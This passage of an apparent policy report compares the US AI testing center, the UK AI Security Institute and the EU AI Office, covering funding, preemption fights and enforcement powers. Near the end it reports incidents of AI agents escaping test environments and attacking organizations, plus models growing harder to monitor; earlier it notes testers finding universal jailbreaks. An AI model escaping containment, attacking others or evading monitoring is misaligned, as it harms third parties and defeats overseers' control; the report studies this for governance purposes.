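| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Probably $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Audits by licensed private organizations; three-year preemption of state laws | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) | Unclear | Audits, incident reports and risk plans; preemption in those areas | Introduced in July; Trahan is redrafting it |
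| Future of AI Innovation Act | Young (R), Cantwell (D) | No sum in the section on the center | None | Proposed in the Senate |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Unclear; the NSA does the reviews | NSA review before release, with recommendations that generally bind | Introduced in November; in two House committees |

### Why the figure stayed at $20 million

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient." In committee he offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million a year and another to remove the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. Roll Call reports that Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favored a higher sum but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill."

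Babin was probably thinking of the conditions that House Republican leaders set for bringing a bill to the floor. Since 2011, whenever Republicans have controlled the House, their leaders have generally expected a bill that authorizes money for a new program to include an end date and cut another authorization by the same amount. A $100 million center would then need a cut five times as large as a $20 million one. The expectation would also explain the five-year expiry. Republican leaders can waive these conditions, and a Democratic majority would not have to keep them.

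IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of what the center needs. It listed the jobs that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gives the center and estimated the staff needed for each, assuming about $350,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads. Doing all of these jobs would cost $84 million a year. A limited version of the center, which would run basic evaluations and have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners, would cost $26 million. IFP campaigns for more funding, so it has some reason to aim high. But for computing it adds only 8% to staff and overhead costs, which seems low for an office that has to run large models repeatedly. On these figures, the House bill would authorize too little even for the limited version.

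### Who supports the center, and why

OpenAI made the most ambitious public request in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which asks Congress to make the center permanent, give it flexible hiring rules and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. Once the center had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before release. The center could recommend changes but could not block a release. Congress would also preempt state laws on the same risks.

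OpenAI would gain a good deal from this. It would face one examiner it already knows, under one set of rules, and would still make the final decision on when to release a model. It also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models without a recognized safety evaluation, which would favor companies that already work with the center. These benefits do not make the proposal bad, and a mandatory evaluation would still give the government more than it has now.

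Eight days later, Anthropic made a different proposal, which would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Developers therefore agree that the government should test models but disagree about what should happen when a model does badly.

Advocacy groups mostly want money for the center. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations, including Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators to increase funding. None of the frontier developers signed their letter. Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion for the year, including $10 million for the center. Some of the groups exist because of concern about catastrophic risk, but their letter is mainly about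 American leadership and competitiveness, evidently because they thought a Republican committee would find this more persuasive.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources." FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he also wanted to recruit talented people from industry for temporary posts. If The Information's later account is right, Kratsios was already helping to manage the center and was asking for money for an office partly under his control. His support is still valuable because it makes it harder for Republicans to treat the center as a leftover from the Biden administration.

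Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, said she would have voted for Obernolte's $100 million. Obernolte wants uniform national rules and cited OpenAI's loss of control over its agents as a reason to hurry. Committee members also have an institutional interest in keeping the work at NIST, which they oversee, because they would lose influence if it went to the NSA.

The center has broad support, but nobody has yet given up much for it. Babin did not risk the bill's passage to seek a larger sum, and OpenAI coupled its support with a request for preemption.

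### The price of industry support

A company that sells the same model in every state would rather follow one set of rules than several, so it has a reason to accept federal duties if Congress removes the state ones in exchange. Otherwise, it might prefer that Congress do nothing. Obernolte and Trahan tried to win a majority with this bargain.

Their June draft would have frozen state laws on AI model development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. They feared that companies would use the provision in court to strike down other state measures.

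The FRONTIER Act replaced the freeze with a narrower restriction. Its Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the frontier safety laws that states have been passing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that states could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate those who use AI.

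Democrats had reason to hesitate, because California's law is already in force, while the federal system would depend on audit standards and tests that do not yet exist. Khan warns that if Congress preempts state law first, there could be a period when the state rules are gone and the federal ones do not work yet. OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this by delaying preemption until a federal framework is "in place," but Congress can enact a framework years before anyone is able to run it.

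The House has not voted on the bill, so we can't know how many votes it lost because of preemption. The best evidence that preemption hurt its support is that Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, has abandoned the original clause. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she released an outline on November 19 that would turn the clause into a floor. If federal law gave developers ten days to report a serious incident, for example, a floor would let a state keep a three-day deadline but not a 30-day one.

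A floor protects the public better, but it gives companies much less, since any state could still go further. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel in December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By that standard, a floor hardly counts as a concession to industry. Trahan may therefore gain support from Democrats but lose it from the companies and Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

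The dispute is over preemption of state AI laws, not the center. Every member of the Science Committee who voted on the bill to codify the center voted yes, and that bill would not preempt state AI laws. Codification has become harder because it is also part of the larger bargain, where it helps make preemption more attractive.

### When a review runs out of time

OpenAI's blueprint and the Gottheimer bill both let a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline for reviewing it. Khan objects that such a review constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the capacity to carry it out. If the center has enough staff to test four models at once and companies submit six, two may be released untested even if the law requires testing.

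Capacity may be less of a problem than this suggests. The center completed more than 40 evaluations between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, or roughly two a month, on a very small budget. It could probably meet most deadlines by making each test narrower. But a hurried evaluation would satisfy the law and look reassuring, which makes this danger harder to notice than a missed deadline.

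A deadline need not ruin a review. Under a 1976 law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. Officials can demand more information, and the companies then cannot complete the merger until some time after they supply it. Officials can also sue to stop the merger after the waiting period ends. An AI law could work similarly, pausing the deadline while the agency waits for information and letting it act later if it finds something alarming.

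The harm to the public from a missed deadline also depends on the agency's powers. Under OpenAI's plan, the center could not stop a release even if it finished on time, so a missed deadline would mainly leave the public without a report before the model came out. The Gottheimer bill generally makes the NSA's recommendations a condition of release, so a missed deadline could let a company avoid a safeguard the law would otherwise have required. However, the NSA has far more people to call on than the center does.

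The deadline's effect on political support seems more serious. In 1992, drug companies agreed to pay fees for more reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration. They could not sell a new drug until the agency approved it, so a shortage of reviewers cost them money. But when a missed deadline lets a product through, a company that dislikes reviews has some reason to want an understaffed reviewer. Opponents could weaken the requirement every year in the appropriations process, where few voters would notice, without having to repeal it.

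### The position in December 2026

Obernolte hopes to pass his summer bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti. Republicans will lose their House majority that day, and any bill that has not become law will expire, including the one the Science Committee approved unanimously. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but the legislative process would start over.

Democrats have less reason to hurry. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Next year she will not need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. She will still need some in the Senate, where most bills require 60 votes, and President Trump can veto the bill. A bill that only codifies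 and funds the center could probably pass the Senate and avoid a veto more easily than one that also regulates developers.

The center's budget is a more immediate problem. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, and in late November the center was still funded at $10 million a year, although the president had requested $27 million. With the technology loan used up, the center would have about a third less to spend than in 2026 if Congress repeated last year's appropriation.

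## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, like the American center, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory basis. But it has several times as much money, and three prime ministers from two parties have backed it.

### From Bletchley Park to the Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023, around the time of its international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a £100 million task force that Sunak had set up earlier that year under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls it the world's first publicly backed AI safety institute. Labour kept it, with Hogarth as chair, after winning the July 2024 election. Andy Burnham, who in July 2026 became the second Labour prime minister since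 that election, has kept it too. Henry de Zoete, one of its two directors, used to advise Sunak on AI.

By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Press comparisons with the American center imply a budget of about £65 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which does not give the period. If the money is for three years, it will raise the yearly budget by about 60%. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives a figure of £500 million, but this also covers cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

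The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Burnham broke up the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Burnham did not need a vote in Parliament to do this.

Two business groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, had urged him to keep the department. Their letter, quoted in Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, mentioned the institute, by its old name, as a reason. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that such reorganizations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Business support did not save the department, but the institute moved closer to the prime minister and soon got more money. British ministers tend to end agencies that earlier ministers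 created, so the institute did better than that history would predict.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a team, run with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI, and a separate agreement with Anthropic intended to help the economy grow. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, according to Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025).

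Some of the press thought the institute was giving up its original job. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* wrote that it would stop looking at bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. This was only partly right:

| Area of work | After February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack | Kept, and more prominent |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team with the Home Office |
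| Loss of human control over AI | Kept |
| Manipulation and disruption of society | Kept in the research agenda of May 2025 |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Ruled out |

Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better described the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, he said that dangers might also come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A year later, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute was still researching loss of control. Hogarth said that the institute had focused on security from the start, which is mostly true of its testing.

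The new name made the institute's work easier to explain to the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies, which are permanent and powerful parts of the state. It probably also helped relations with Washington. Three days before the Munich speech, Vice President Vance had attacked excessive regulation at the Paris AI summit, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) discusses the new name alongside the Trump administration's attitude to AI safety. No minister has said that pleasing the Americans was a motive, but the timing makes it plausible.

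Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, complained that the government was moving away from safety toward national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The AI Now Institute objected to the defense partnership in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, arguing that frontier models have weaknesses that make them dangerous in military use.

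The critics were right that something was lost, though the loss was perhaps more political than scientific. People who are refused a job or a benefit by a biased system can now expect nothing from the institute, and the groups that represent them have little reason to defend it.

### What ministers and developers get from it

The institute's work on Anthropic's Mythos shows how it makes itself useful. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and the institute was among the few organizations that got to test it. About a week later, technology secretary Kendall and security minister Jarvis (2026) warned British companies in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that AI could now do hacking work that used to need rare expertise. Tom Quinn of the technology site DIGIT reports that they cited the institute's finding that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months.

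Four months earlier the institute had put the doubling time at eight months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. At that rate, the length of cyber task that a model could finish alone would grow nearly threefold in a year, compared with eightfold at the new rate. Ministers can act on such a finding, and these two ministers told businesses to adopt official security guidance and use the services of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defense agency. They imposed no new duties, so the effect depended on whether companies followed the advice.

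The institute gives developers free tests by people who are good at breaking models. The Computer Weekly article reports that the institute's testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A universal jailbreak is a method that reliably gets around a model's safety rules. The institute can claim some credit for the longer times, because OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge vulnerabilities that it found. But the companies also test their own models, and nobody has separated the effects of the two kinds of testing.

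The institute also gave Burnham a policy. On November 29, 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that current safety techniques had serious limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham cited the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards and offer its expertise to other countries.

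The institute's first trends report, in December 2025, had avoided policy recommendations. The letter was closer to a warning, and Burnham asked the institute to publish it. For now, the institute is in a much better position than the American center. But it also means that a prime minister decides whether the public reads such a letter.

The intelligence agencies are a steadier source of support. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in early 2026, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Security Institute*. In October the government asked the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to work out how to contain AI agents that get out of control. The agencies' concern also makes it easier for the opposition to take the subject seriously. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a debate in January by citing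 a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The institute has won some support outside government by paying for research. By February 2026, its Alignment Project, which funds work on keeping AI systems under human control, had £27 million from several partners, according to the institute. Researchers who receive these grants have a direct interest in the institute's survival, but they are few and can put little pressure on a minister.

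Support from developers carries a risk of capture. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter to the AI minister, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing a public agency that funds research. The agency is not the institute, and the letter does not accuse Clifford of misusing information, but the case shows how small a group of people moves between Britain's AI policy and the companies.

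### Losing access to Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026, without giving the institute access. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access to the model.

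Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior American official claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. If so, the institute was still able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But a late American review could leave the institute no time to run its own tests before a model is released.

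On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treats this as the end of an American block. That may be too generous, because the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini. He said he was confident about future access but, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, admitted that nobody "reliant on someone else's technology" could count on any arrangement being permanent.

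A British law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could require companies to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain, and most developers would probably comply to keep their British customers. But such a rule would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not available in Britain. And if the American government prohibited a company from sharing a model, the company would have to obey and give up the British market for a while. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is also American.

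### The bill that has not come

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said that a bill would make their testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government then repeatedly delayed the bill, and in October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee that even the consultation on it had been postponed to 2026.

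On September 14, 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that the institute has no statutory power. The committee wanted to give the institute a basis in statute. It also recommended banning certain uses of AI and putting more responsibility on developers, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

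The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, which are largely outside the institute's work. The committee's support is therefore welcome but indirect, because a regulator designed around those concerns might have little use for a laboratory that tests AI models for bioweapons risks.

Existing regulators were not pressing for a single AI regulator either. At least 13 of them already deal with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and those that gave evidence in February wanted more money and closer cooperation. The privacy regulator told the committee that the problems in its field were not "insurmountable under the current legislation." A new AI regulator would presumably take over some of their work, so their lack of enthusiasm is unsurprising. But they may also be right that money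 matters more than new powers.

The government missed its two-month deadline for replying. When it did reply, it said it would keep the law under review but did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statute for the institute, as the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports.

Two other bills are relevant. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced one in September to ban the development of superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance of passing without government backing. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan said in October that ministers were considering adding AI incidents and near misses to the reporting requirement. Nuala Polo of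 the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers," according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

A reasonable argument for leaving the institute without powers is that companies show it unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. This also lets its staff talk frankly with the companies' engineers. If the institute could impose fines, the companies' lawyers would want to join those conversations. Parliament could avoid this problem by giving the powers to a separate regulator and requiring companies by law to provide access to their models. The argument for relying on goodwill weakened in September, when the institute lost access to a model even though it had not offended anyone.

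### What a hostile minister could undo

The institute has so far survived a change of party and a change of prime minister by being useful to whoever was in office. The US Office of Technology Assessment was also useful, but Congress closed it within a year of a change in party control. The institute is safer in one respect, because the ministers who use its work also control its budget. But for the same reason, it would have few defenders if those ministers stopped wanting the work.

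Parliament could do little to help. It votes money to whole departments, and only ministers can propose spending, so MPs cannot give the institute more than the government requests. Britain therefore has no equivalent of the American appropriators who protect an agency from its own administration. MPs could make closure embarrassing, but the institute has not tried very hard to win their support. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, had been trying to arrange a meeting since July. In September he complained that the institute had only just replied and had proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). An institute worried about its future might have replied faster, but one badly handled request during a reorganization proves little.

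A hostile minister could order the institute to stop publishing, rule out more subjects as Kyle did with bias, move its staff or close it. A statute would force a debate and a vote before closure, although a British government with a solid majority would usually win. Without a statute, the main restraint is that the government would lose testers who are hard to replace, and the cyber agencies would lose early warning of what new models can do.

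Those agencies would probably continue the cyber testing under another name, and the Home Office might do the same for the work on crime. Research on loss of control is more at risk, because its most important customer is Burnham. He took it up publicly only in late November, after a summer of incidents with escaped AI agents, and his successor could drop it without damaging any other department's work.

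## The European AI Office

Developers are free to stop showing their models to the British and American testing bodies, but the European AI Office can respond to a refusal with a legal demand and, eventually, a fine. Its powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds companies in all 27 European Union countries. The Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers have had duties since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026.

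### What the Office can compel

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that increase in severity:

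1. The Office can demand documents and other information from a provider.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists raises a formal alert, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. The provider has to give them access, which can include the source code.
3. The Office can require a provider to comply with the law or reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can restrict the model's sale, or require the provider to withdraw or recall it.

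The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum above €9 billion. Alternatively, a provider can offer to fix a problem, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case, as it often does in competition law.

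Developers can sell a model in Europe without the Office's prior approval, so its powers do not amount to a licensing system. The Office also has little power over models that developers keep off the European market, so it would not have helped much with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld from British testers.

### Part of the Commission

The Commission set up the Office by its own decision before the AI Act had passed. *Latest Wave of Obligations Under the EU AI Act Take Effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) dates that decision to January 24, 2024. The Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, and the Act defines it as a function of the Commission. The Commission could therefore rename it, merge it with another unit or move its staff without a vote in the European Parliament. But it would still have the duties and powers in the Act, and would have to assign them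 to someone. No law protects the work of the US federal center in this way.

The Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Two of the teams do most of the regulating. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people, and the AI safety team, which deals with the most advanced models, had 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, but she was probably counting just one of the two teams.

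The other half of the Office mostly promotes AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists units for robotics, innovation, health and "societal good," and says the Office's tasks include helping European companies adopt AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission also combined promotion and safety, and critics eventually used this against it. The conflict between the two roles is milder in Brussels because most frontier developers are American, and the Office has less reason to protect them than to protect Mistral, the leading French developer.

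The Commission has asked for 38 more posts. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, treats them as settled, but Soares notes that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission has advertised contract jobs in the two regulating teams and expects about 40 to open during 2027, which would increase the teams by more than half, to around 110 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

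The Office's costs are part of the Commission's budget, so staff numbers are the easiest way to judge its size. If each of the 72 people in the two teams costs €150,000 a year with overheads, the teams cost about €11 million, excluding computing and outside testers. The British institute's budget is about seven times as large, but it also covers computing and research grants. Very large online platforms pay a yearly fee for their supervision under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The AI Act has no such fee, so the Office has to compete with the rest of the Commission for every post.

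### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the fight of 2023

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and barely dealt with general-purpose models. France proposed adding rules for these models in 2022 (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). In late 2023, however, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that developers should regulate themselves so that European companies could compete with American ones.

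Kraus connects France's change of position to Mistral, which had raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and President Macron's former minister for digital affairs, warned that the costs of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral." Germany had a similar reason to worry about Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that announced more than $500 million in new funding that November from investors including Bosch and the owner of Lidl.

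France, Germany and Italy were one country short of being able to block the Act. A law like this needs support in the EU Council from 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block it, and these three had nearly half. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the largest. All 27 governments accepted this in February 2024.

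The same month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed those who had defended it as Europe's independent alternative. Later that year, Aleph Alpha moved away from competing to build large general models. The companies' interests changed much faster than the law could, though this doesn't prove that the two governments were wrong about the costs.

The Act's supporters also wanted different things from it. Leicht (2024) writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that AI safety advocates mainly wanted the rules for general-purpose models, while a broad coalition of civil society groups had won many other concessions. To save the model rules, the safety advocates had to help save the whole bill, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. Leicht thought this had made the Act very unpopular in the countries that mattered most for AI, and that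 the Office was facing criticism over the Act.

He recommended building testing institutes before regulators because they provoke less opposition. The record since then only partly supports him. The British institute has done well without regulatory powers, but the American center, which also lacks them, has declined. The Office has kept its powers and may get more staff.

### The request for a pause

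In July 2025, after the Act had passed, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of it for two years. The pause would have covered the model rules, which were due to apply a month later, and the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. The Commission refused, and the model rules applied on time.

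In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a delay for the high-risk rules. The part on AI entered into force on July 27, 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains what it changed:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
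| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
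| High-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The delay will have a lasting effect because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without complying. The terms are stricter for systems that public authorities use.

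The Omnibus also made the Office responsible for supervising AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. This suggests that lawmakers did not want to weaken the Office, though they added the work before agreeing to the extra staff.

The official reasons for the delay were late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Both were real problems, but James Q. Wilson's scheme suggests another reason the high-risk rules were easier to delay than the model rules. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of European companies, which employ voters and have their governments' attention, while the model rules apply mainly to a handful of American companies.

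### American objections

Those American companies have the support of a powerful government. Kraus reports that the Trump administration lobbied against efforts to implement the AI Act, and that in February 2025 the president threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules harmed American companies. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Within three weeks, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States.

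The dispute grew in July 2026, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress had asked Trump for an investigation under Section 301, a part of American trade law that lets the president retaliate with tariffs. *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (CBS News) reports that he then promised one.

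The lawmakers' request concerned only the two platform laws. But a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably bring the AI Act into the same dispute, and the EU could face tariffs on cars or wine because of a decision about AI safety. Carmakers and winegrowers would then have a reason to oppose strict enforcement, even though they do not object to the Office.

American pressure does not seem to have changed the law so far. The Omnibus did not postpone the model rules, which would have been the obvious ones to delay if Washington had decided its contents. The pressure may have had more effect on how the Commission uses its powers, because the Commission can treat a company leniently without a vote, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

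### Who signed the code of practice

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

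This list of signatories is encouraging for the Office, but it is weaker evidence of support than it seems. The Act also applies to companies that don't sign, so a company gives up little by signing and gets more predictable treatment. Mistral signed even though its chief executive had asked for a two-year pause that summer. By September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies asking for industry-led safety standards in Europe, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. These companies may accept supervision but still want to write most of the rules themselves.

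As far as anyone can tell, Meta has faced few consequences for refusing to sign the code. Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Those requests could mean a good deal of work for lawyers, but they aren't a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers known by name to have received safety questions since August, both signed the code.

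Informal contact may matter more than a signature. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left some leading developers out of its first round of safety questions because it had already been in close dialogue with them. This rewards companies for talking to the Office early, but outsiders can't tell whether the Commission left a company alone because its answers were good or because the company was friendly.

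### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Mätzler's date is more likely right because his firm represents developers who have to deal with the Office.

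One set of requests went to leading developers and covered how they secure their models, use outside testers and monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information," but providers of general-purpose models must answer them, and the Commission can fine providers for false or incomplete replies.

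The most serious matter before the Office is a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models attacked three other organizations. Both companies reported incidents to the Office, as the Act requires. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

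On November 6 the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

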